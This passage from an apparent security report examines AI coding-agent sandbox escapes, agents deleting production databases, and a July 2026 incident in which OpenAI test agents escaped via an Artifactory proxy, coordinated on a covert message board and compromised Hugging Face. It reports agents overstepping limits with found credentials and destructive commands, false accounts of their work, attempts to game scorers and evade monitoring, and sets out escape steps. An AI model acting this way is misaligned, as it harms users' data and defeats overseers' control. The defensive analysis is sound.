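Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Bugcrowd couldn't reproduce it at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied with a video of a successful attempt and argued that refusals vary from one run to the next, so the software around the model has to limit the damage when the model complies. OpenAI agreed on a severity of 8.6, released the fix on 4 February and paid a bounty.

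*WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's database, says that Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and asks for approval if they could do more than read. The entry lists no CVE number. Fogel's summary gives an identifier, but his timeline shows that it belongs to an earlier Codex flaw.

### Docker as a privileged local service

Docker's background service starts and manages containers for any program that can send it commands. On Linux it normally runs as root and can share any of the host's folders with a container. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) therefore describes access to the service as equivalent to administrator rights on the host. On a Mac, Docker runs containers in a virtual machine that can still reach the user's files.

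Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI used macOS sandboxes built on allowlists. Lisichkin's *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026) reports that the agents still got access to the user's home folder by having Docker start a container that could reach it. The sandbox restricted the agent's process but not Docker's, so Docker became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

This flaw is fixed only in Cursor, although Pillar's summary marks it simply as fixed. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) confirms the fix and adds that the attack required Docker Desktop and another developer tool. OpenAI paid Lisichkin for the report but classed it as informational, because Codex blocks connections to local services unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

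OpenAI is right that the default settings prevent this, because Codex ships with the network off. Lisichkin turned it on for the test. Many developers will do the same to download a package, and they may not expect that setting to affect a service on their own machine. AkitaOnRails' sandbox now leaves Docker off until the user opts in, and it displays a warning. Developers whose projects need containers must either accept the risk or give the agent a separate Docker service.

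### Google's two downgrades

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their priority because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit, since an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* relays a report that Google patched neither flaw. Only two vendors, Cursor and OpenAI, released patches, not three as the article says, and OpenAI fixed only one of the two flaws that affected Codex.

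Google's reasoning is fairly persuasive for the denylist. Lisichkin (2026) reports in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that the attack works only if the user has turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has set commands to run without approval. The reasoning is less persuasive for the editor task, which bypassed Secure Mode and needed only a restart. Developers also routinely open unfamiliar projects. Google has treated a similar problem more seriously before. CyberScoop reports that Google patched an earlier Secure Mode bypass from Pillar in under eight weeks and paid a bounty.

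### How likely such attacks are

Pillar's demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but not how common they were. Most used a direct request to the agent, whereas a hidden instruction would first have to overcome the model's resistance to following it. Pillar also sells a product that monitors this gap, so it benefits when companies worry about it, but the vendors' fixes show that the flaws were real.

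There is little independent evidence of how often attackers exploit these flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) includes an automated forecast from June, a month before Pillar published its demonstration, that gave the Cursor hook flaw about a 0.14% chance of exploitation within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the earlier flaw in Cursor's Git settings, but it did so within hours of the flaw's publication. Both assessments were made too early to show much about what happened later.

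### From a project to a build server

Many companies use build servers, which test and package code whenever a developer uploads it. These servers also read instructions from the project, and they often hold credentials for publishing software. A harmful file can therefore affect more than the laptop it came from.

An earlier Codex flaw shows how this could happen. Codex automatically ran commands in a project's configuration, so anyone able to contribute to the project could plant one. Check Point Research warned that a build server running Codex on the project would run the command too, and that the attacker might then tamper with the finished software, but it did not report a real case. Codex also based its trust on the configuration's location instead of its contents, so an attacker could get a harmless entry merged into the project and replace it later without triggering another approval.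 TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0.

### Protecting files and turning off automatic actions

The simplest remedy is to make the riskiest files read-only. Codex does this for Git's folder, and if that folder's entry points to another location, Codex protects that location too. Codex's own settings folder also stays read-only unless the user overrides the rule, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. These protections are less convenient for the developer because the agent needs permission to write to Git's folder before it can make a commit.

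This protection covers only the files on the list, as Antigravity's missing entry shows. An allowlist would be safer, but Lisichkin expects one to interrupt real work in its first week. He also doesn't consider it a full solution, because the editor would still trust whatever the agent was allowed to write.

Cohen would prefer that editors not run an agent's settings automatically. He suggests a separate approval that shows the command and the file it came from, and Backslash Security recommends turning automatic tasks off. Developers would then have to start some tasks by hand and answer more approval requests, at the risk of approval fatigue. The setting that turns automatic tasks off also has to be stored where the agent can't write, because in Antigravity the agent could turn them back on through the project's own settings.

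### Working on a separate copy

Docker Sandboxes normally gives the agent the developer's actual project folder. In its clone mode, Docker makes that folder read-only and the agent works on a copy. Git doesn't transfer hooks or local settings between copies, so if the developer brings the work back through Git, the agent's changes to them remain in the copy. Build files and editor tasks usually do transfer, because Git treats them like any other file.

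Collabnix, a community site about containers, describes a lighter arrangement that gives each agent its own *worktree*, a separate working folder for the same repository. Several agents can then work at once without overwriting one another's files. But worktrees share their hooks and most settings with the main repository, so they give little protection if an agent can write to those shared files.

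With either method, the developer has to merge the changes and resolve conflicts instead of watching edits appear in the editor. Files that Git doesn't track, such as local test data, need copying separately.

A separate copy also gives someone time to review the work. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises developers to review an agent's changes as they would a stranger's contribution before trusting them on the host. If the agent edits the real folder, that review may come too late. Cursor's hooks ran as soon as the agent finished its turn, and its Python extension could run an altered copy of Python when a new environment appeared.

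Review takes time, and a long session can change hundreds of files, so it makes sense to start with the files that run automatically, including hooks if the agent had access to them. The other files still need review before they become part of a product, and the University of Cambridge tells its developers that a sandbox doesn't replace that review.

### Moving the other tools inside

The remaining option is to run Git, the build tools and the editor's extensions in the same sandbox as the agent. An altered copy of Python would then run with the agent's permissions instead of the user's. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues for isolating the whole working environment, because an agent sandboxed alone still depends on the host for basic jobs such as installing packages. Docker sells this kind of environment, but Pillar's findings support the argument.

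Docker Sandboxes also runs a separate Docker service inside each virtual machine, so an agent can build containers without contacting the host's service. But Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, notes that both Docker Sandboxes and Claude Code's sandbox let the agent edit the user's real project folder by default. If the user then opens that folder in an ordinary editor on the host, the virtual machine does not stop the editor from running files the agent wrote.

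Developers who move everything into the sandbox have a second set of tools to install and update, and a virtual machine takes up memory and disk space. The tools may also need logins, for example to upload code or download private packages. Those logins must then be in the sandbox, where the agent can use them too.

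## Damage done without an attacker or an escape

A sandbox protects what is outside it. The project, database or account that an agent works on has to be within its reach, so an agent can ruin it without an attacker and without breaking any rule the sandbox enforces. If Ana's agent has permission to edit her project, it usually also has permission to delete it. Such damage takes several forms:

- A destructive command works as designed, but on the wrong target.
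- A program exhausts a resource such as memory, processor time or disk space, and other programs slow down or crash.
- A change stops halfway and leaves the system inconsistent. For example, a script that moves customers from one table to another may fail after copying half of them.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a service that writes and hosts applications. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's production database, which held live data on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

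The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. His freeze was only text in a prompt, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a news report from The Register. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that rollbacks covered database changes. Lemkin called the agent's answer a lie, but the agent had no access to that documentation, so it may have made the answer up.

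Fortune (2025) reports that the agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent produced the explanation after the event and had just been wrong about the rollback.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026

Terraform is a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure, and it keeps a *state file* listing everything it manages. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code run Terraform for a new website. To save about $5 to $10 a month, he put the site in the same setup as DataTalks.Club, a course platform with two and a half years of students' work, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He describes what happened on his blog, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*:

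1. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed and started building everything again. Grigorev stopped it partway, which left some duplicates.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.
3. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
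4. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, which removes everything in the state file. That file now listed the live platform.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the destroy command would have removed only the duplicates if the old state file had stayed in its archive.

The agent had permission to run Terraform on the live infrastructure, and Grigorev let the command go ahead because it seemed logical. The command deleted the database and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent and now runs every Terraform command by hand.

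### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

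The agent found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request to delete the volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data and the volume's backups.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains. He says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to one purpose. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens did exist, but admits that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. The narrower tokens cover a workspace, a project or an environment, so one limited to staging might have prevented the loss even without a separate permission for deletions.

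PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April.

Companies sometimes dispute whether an agent or its permissions caused a loss. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters, an AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool, and says the disruption affected one service in one region. Both explanations can be true, since the role could have given Kiro the access it needed to delete the environment. AWS has since required peer review for access to production, according to The Stack.

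### Code that exhausts the machine

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to solve code-breaking puzzles with Python. Some of its programs needed far too much memory. One tried to build a list of every possible six-character string. With the 95 printable ASCII characters, that is 95⁶, or about 735 billion entries, which would take more than four terabytes even at one byte per character. The Python server ran the program without any limit, and its container ran out of memory and crashed.

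The model was trying to solve the puzzle, and testing every possibility is a reasonable method when there are few. Muzsai and colleagues also noticed that hints could make smaller models more likely to use this method and crash the environment.

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested how hosted code interpreters respond to requests that use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. The benchmark has 60 direct requests, such as repeatedly encoding and decoding an array for a minute or two. Another 60 requests include an innocent explanation, such as calibrating a server, and each comes in 20 versions, for a total of 1,260 prompts.

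| Model | Refused | Completed | Timed out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 38.9% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 10.5% |

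"Other" includes requests where the model suggested a safer version, asked a question or wrote code that didn't do what was asked. The Gemini models timed out most often, probably because Google stops code after 30 seconds.

Chua concludes that innocent explanations weakened the models' defences, but the results are mixed. The model o4-mini refused 7.4% of the requests that came with an explanation and almost none of the direct ones. GPT-4.1 classified all the answers, including its own. *Running in CIRCLE?* gives the time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of similar benchmarks, notes that CIRCLE has a single author and reports no measure of agreement between raters.

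Completing a request also wasn't necessarily harmful. Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of hosted interpreters, such as 1 to 2 GB of memory, and many would be legitimate if a customer really were testing a server. The low refusal rates are mainly a reason for providers to enforce limits themselves rather than rely on the model to judge which heavy workloads are acceptable.

### Limits on time, memory and processes

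An operator can set a separate limit for each resource:

- A time limit ends a program that runs too long. It should count elapsed time as well as processor time, because a program that is only waiting uses almost no processor time.
- A memory limit makes the kernel end a process when the group it belongs to uses too much.
- A process limit stops a program that keeps starting copies of itself.
- A disk quota prevents one program from filling storage that others need.

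The generated code should have lower limits than the rest of the container. Otherwise the kernel may kill the server that runs the code, and the agent would lose its variables and connection. Muzsai and colleagues recommend time and memory limits along with a list of permitted instructions.

Strict limits also stop useful work, because a large build may need several gigabytes and half an hour. Developers can give such jobs more resources, but they need to know the limits. Chua found no documented time limit for the interpreters of OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral.

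Stopping a task has to end every process it started. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) relays a Windows user's report that an agent in Claude Code was supposed to remove temporary files but began deleting personal ones. The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued. It lasted about 50 minutes in total and removed 116 GB. Claude Code then checked that the main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was wrong, although the folders were empty.

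A limit can itself cause damage if it ends a program in the middle of a change. The operator then needs a way to restore the state from before the program started.

### Snapshots and rollback

A snapshot records the state of files or a database at one moment, and a rollback restores that state. The simplest method copies everything in advance, which is slow for large projects. A faster method keeps the original data in place and stores only what changes afterwards.

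A rollback has to restore the code and the database to the same moment, or the restored program may query a column that no longer exists. Replit's checkpoints save both, together with the agent's conversation. According to Neon, the company behind Replit's databases, previewing an old checkpoint opens a separate branch of the database as it was at that moment, without making a full copy. The user can then try the old version without touching the live data.

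Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies the idea to individual commands. The system borrows from database *transactions*, in which either the whole change takes effect or none of it does. It runs commands on its allowlist immediately and blocks those on its denylist. Before any other command, it copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

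Yan reports that the system blocked every dangerous command and rolled back every failed one, with an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction. The evidence is thin, with 80 attempts, 20 in each of four categories, based on only ten scenarios. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The model had about 26 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, so it was unlikely to write the unusual commands that a leading model might. Chen and Lin's results suggest that many such commands would get past the denylist.

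The 14.5% also doesn't match Yan's timings. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. Copying the 250 MB project took most of the extra time, so copying a 25 GB project at the same speed would add about three minutes to each command. Yan's storage system supports faster snapshots, but the prototype didn't use them.

A more basic problem is that the system rolls back only when a command reports an error. A command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success, so the system would discard the snapshot just when the user needed it. Keeping snapshots for a few days would fix this but would take more storage. The deletions at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS all succeeded, and they affected databases that a snapshot of the project folder would not have included.

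### What rollback can't undo

Yan acknowledges that restoring files can't unsend a web request. Recipients still have any emails or payments that were sent. If a script has leaked a password, the owner can change it, but anyone who has already used it still knows what they read.

A program can offset some of these actions with a second action, known as a *compensating transaction*. If an agent starts a cloud server and a later step fails, the system can shut the server down. It can also refund a payment, though the customer may have missed rent in the meantime. Someone has to write the offsetting action for each service in advance, and some actions cannot be offset.

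A rollback can also create inconsistencies with outside services. After PocketOS restored its old backup, its newer customers were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. His staff had to help rental companies rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Staging copies

An agent that works on a staging copy can make mistakes without affecting customers, as long as the copy is really separate. After Lemkin's loss, Replit gave its apps separate databases for development and production, and it now says that its agent can't modify the production database. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes from development to the live database, so if the agent has deleted a column in development, publishing may delete that column's live data. Replit's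 *Data recovery* describes how to restore the production database to an earlier time, up to seven days back on the Core plan.

A copy can also contain links to the original. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in which some folders were links to live files. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. The project's Git history was damaged beyond recovery, so the developers could not use it to restore the files.

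### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but only those made through its website. Another customer had lost a volume through the programming interface on 13 April, and an employee explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface.

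The delay works only if somebody notices the loss in time, and it doesn't help if an agent overwrites records instead of deleting them. It can also be inconvenient. In August, a customer who wanted to remove an unused volume learned from Railway's *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody could shorten the wait. The fixed wait is useful, though, because an agent that could shorten it could also remove the protection.

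Some developer tools add their own checks. Prisma, which makes database software, says that when its tool detects an agent, it blocks the most destructive commands until a person consents. This check protects a database only if the agent uses that tool, and the PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway.

### Separate credentials and backups

The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but the token it found also worked in production. Developers can prevent this by giving the agent a credential for staging only and keeping production credentials off any machine it can search. A separate system or a person then has to make the final change when deploying. This slows urgent repairs, and an agent without production access can't investigate a fault that appears only there. A read-only credential would often be enough for that, though it would still expose customers' data.

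Backups need the same separation. The law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers and lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from the file-storage service Dropbox (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. His system also restores the latest automatic backup to a new database every night and runs a query on it, because he had never fully tested a restore before the loss.

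## The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and similar incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. No human attacker directed them. They got past a network filter, the permissions of a package proxy and the isolation of another company's servers, so several of the boundaries described so far failed in one incident. The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

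The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model receives a program with a specified flaw and must build a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally stop them from doing such work. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

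### The sandbox's intended limits

Each agent had its own container with a terminal, Python and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately, and the containers had no direct connection to the internet. Packages came through Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own servers and that kept copies of what it downloaded. In some other research tasks, agents could also read web pages through a central service called WebCache.

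The agents could contact Artifactory, a proxy that could contact the internet, so what the sandboxed code could reach depended on whether the agents could misuse the proxy. OpenAI had also given many research tasks the same Artifactory credential, so the login did not separate one agent's activity from another's.

### Misuse of the proxy in May

On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It couldn't open them without internet access, so it tried to get Artifactory to fetch them. Security engineers call this *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker can't send directly. The attempt failed, but it left a file in Artifactory.

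Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential already let the agents write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this.

By 26 May, agents had found a working request-forgery flaw, partly through tips from the board. It let them cross the network filter. The interpreter was Artifactory's download function, which turned an address in an agent's request into a connection to the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the board and the forbidden internet access.

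### The June compromise and the rebuild

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. They used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's, which let them bypass Artifactory's permission system. They then installed plugins, which are scripts that add features to Artifactory. The plugin loader executed these scripts, and by 29 June the agents were running their own commands on the Artifactory server.

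OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a scan for open services on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July.

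While investigating the outage, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and the plugins. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new research tasks, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

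The repair worked against the flaw it was designed to fix. Three early attempts to reach outside sites through the new server failed, and on 9 July agents tried to regain administrator access and failed. But Artifactory still connected the agents to the internet, so anyone who found another flaw in it could get out the same way.

### Internet access from 8 July

The flaw that let the agents out in July was different from the one they used in June, though some accounts describe only one. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached a public bug-tracking site through Artifactory. They again got past the network filter by having the proxy make requests for them. That evening they set up another message board in Artifactory, using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

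On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second tried to contact the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. It then connected through Artifactory, a proxy whose traffic the controls had to allow. Agents did not need to break out of the container to reach the internet, since others had already been online for more than a day.

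The agents also took over a container at Modal, a cloud provider. A Modal customer was using the container to run CyberGym, a similar benchmark, and had left it open to the public without a login. The container had ordinary internet access, and the agents used it as their base for the attack on Hugging Face.

JFrog later fixed a group of flaws. In its release notes for one version of Artifactory, the company credited OpenAI with finding eight (Willison, 2026).

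### Inside Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face lets anyone upload a dataset, and its servers process the files to show a preview. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a processing server return some of its own files, including credentials. The software that read the data format had treated part of the upload as a request to open local files. No outside code had run on the server yet.

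That afternoon, the agents moved from reading files to running commands. They used template injection, a form of code injection, by putting code in a dataset's settings, which a template engine on the server evaluated without a sandbox. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers.

By the end of 11 July, the agents had escaped the processing containers and gained root access to one of the machines running them. On 12 July, they gained administrative access to clusters of servers, which OpenAI says was less than 13 hours after the first command in one container. The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code storage and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

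On 13 July, the agents used one of these credentials to propose a change to a private repository, which caused a build server to run their code. Someone closed the proposal before it became part of any product, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

The agents also took over the rebuilt Artifactory on 13 July. This time the interpreter was a deserialiser, which created objects from the data in a Ruby package before checking that this was safe. The agents ran code on the server and stole the key it used to sign login tokens. They had already been online for five days, so they didn't first get out through the Ruby flaw.

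### Hugging Face's own timeline

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered most of the details from logs that the agents had left in the container at Modal. The recovered activity spans about four and a half days, roughly two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

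The two companies' timelines don't match exactly. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face dates the first administrator-level command on the outside machine to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed root access there to 11:34. The companies worked from different logs, and the gap doesn't change the order of events.

Customers suffered little damage given how deep the agents' access was. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, along with some records about search queries. It found no tampering with public models.

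Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had identified the attacker, reports that the company detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts security alerts. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers.

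### The boundaries that held

Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." A corrected account reported by Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the incident to a Modal customer's unsecured endpoint. Modal's isolation appears to have kept the agents inside that customer's container. This wasn't a very demanding test, however, because the agents already had root access and an internet connection inside the container, so they had little reason to break out.

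Permissions also stopped some agents inside Hugging Face. One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a temporary credential for a production machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for stored secrets and broader listings. Other agents later got much further with better credentials.

In another case, OpenAI was partly lucky. Agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's store with their own, so any test that started from that image would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

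### Twelve days without an alert

After tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI didn't connect its agents' activity with an attack on anyone else until after Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring tool finally raised an alert on 19 July about unusual use of Artifactory's accounts. Agents running another internal model had found the stolen signing key, which earlier agents had left in Artifactory's files, and used it to become administrators. Agents also gained administrator access to a cluster that day and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. In a separate run, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape from a container, the kind of escape that SandboxEscapeBench measures.

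The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, which is how OpenAI learned that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

OpenAI staff had noticed the message board in May, and software had detected signs of trouble on 27 June and 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The response to the June alert is the hardest to excuse because the responders had correctly worked out what was happening.

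### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI looked at which tasks had led agents to the board. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved.

Many of the tasks that were never solved are probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified flaw can't produce a working attack. An agent that is told to keep trying and has no legitimate way to succeed will eventually try an illegitimate one. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board.

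Training had made the problem worse. In one training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had root privileges and used them to change the time, and the training system rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. It also found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI believes the habit came from teaching models to work together through an official collaboration tool.

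### The investigation by METR and Redwood

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran the research model.

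OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small percentage of them used the board. Most of the agents that used it joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task, but many thought it would help the group.

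Wijk and colleagues also disagree with the two companies about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI describes them as looking for answers online, but the investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the secret text that counts as a correct answer. They didn't submit it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and thought the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some agents also tried to hide signs of cheating from the automatic scorer, but the successful attempts that investigators found were small tests.

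The investigation had real limits:

- Three people worked at OpenAI for six days, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.
- OpenAI set the scope and could remove anything that wasn't already public. The investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where the text noted it.
- They couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.
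- They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes this narrow window. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of why they failed comes from OpenAI alone.

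### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

The ExploitGym agents ran without three safeguards that OpenAI includes in its products: filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, instructions to stay within the model's limits and, in Codex, an optional automatic reviewer. Customers never had access to the models in this form.

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether these protections would have helped. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and prompt cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the runs and designed the prompt test after it knew what had happened. It also attributes the reduction in attacks to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the Codex harness in another.

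The results don't help much with the original problem, because a company that wants to measure the most a model can do has to remove the filters at some point, and it then depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

### Why layers have to be independent

OpenAI had several layers of protection, and it's natural to expect them to multiply. Suppose that an attacker has to get past three layers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

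0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that all three layers depend on the same service, and that an attacker who controls it gets past all of them. If the service fails once in 100 attempts, the overall failure rate is about one in 100, the same as with one layer. If it fails only once in 1,000 attempts, the overall rate is still about one in 1,000, a thousand times worse than one in a million.

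Repeated attempts raise the risk further, and any of OpenAI's agents that found a way through could post it on the board for the others to use.

Artifactory was the shared weak point in OpenAI's design. It supplied the packages, carried the agents' messages and let them bypass the network filter. A stronger container would not have helped against an agent that could already reach the internet through Artifactory. Hugging Face had a similar weakness. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists a shared credential with the highest administrative rights in the company's Kubernetes software.

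Monitoring can lose its independence in the same way. An attacker with the monitoring tool's credentials might be able to interfere with the system meant to report the attack, so those credentials shouldn't be stored where a compromised cluster can read them.

In June and July, the agents got past one control at a time, kept what they had gained and passed it on. This suggests that OpenAI was too hopeful when it argued in its report that independent controls force a group of agents to get past all of them at once. Independent layers help most when someone notices the first failure and repairs it before the next layer fails.

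### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

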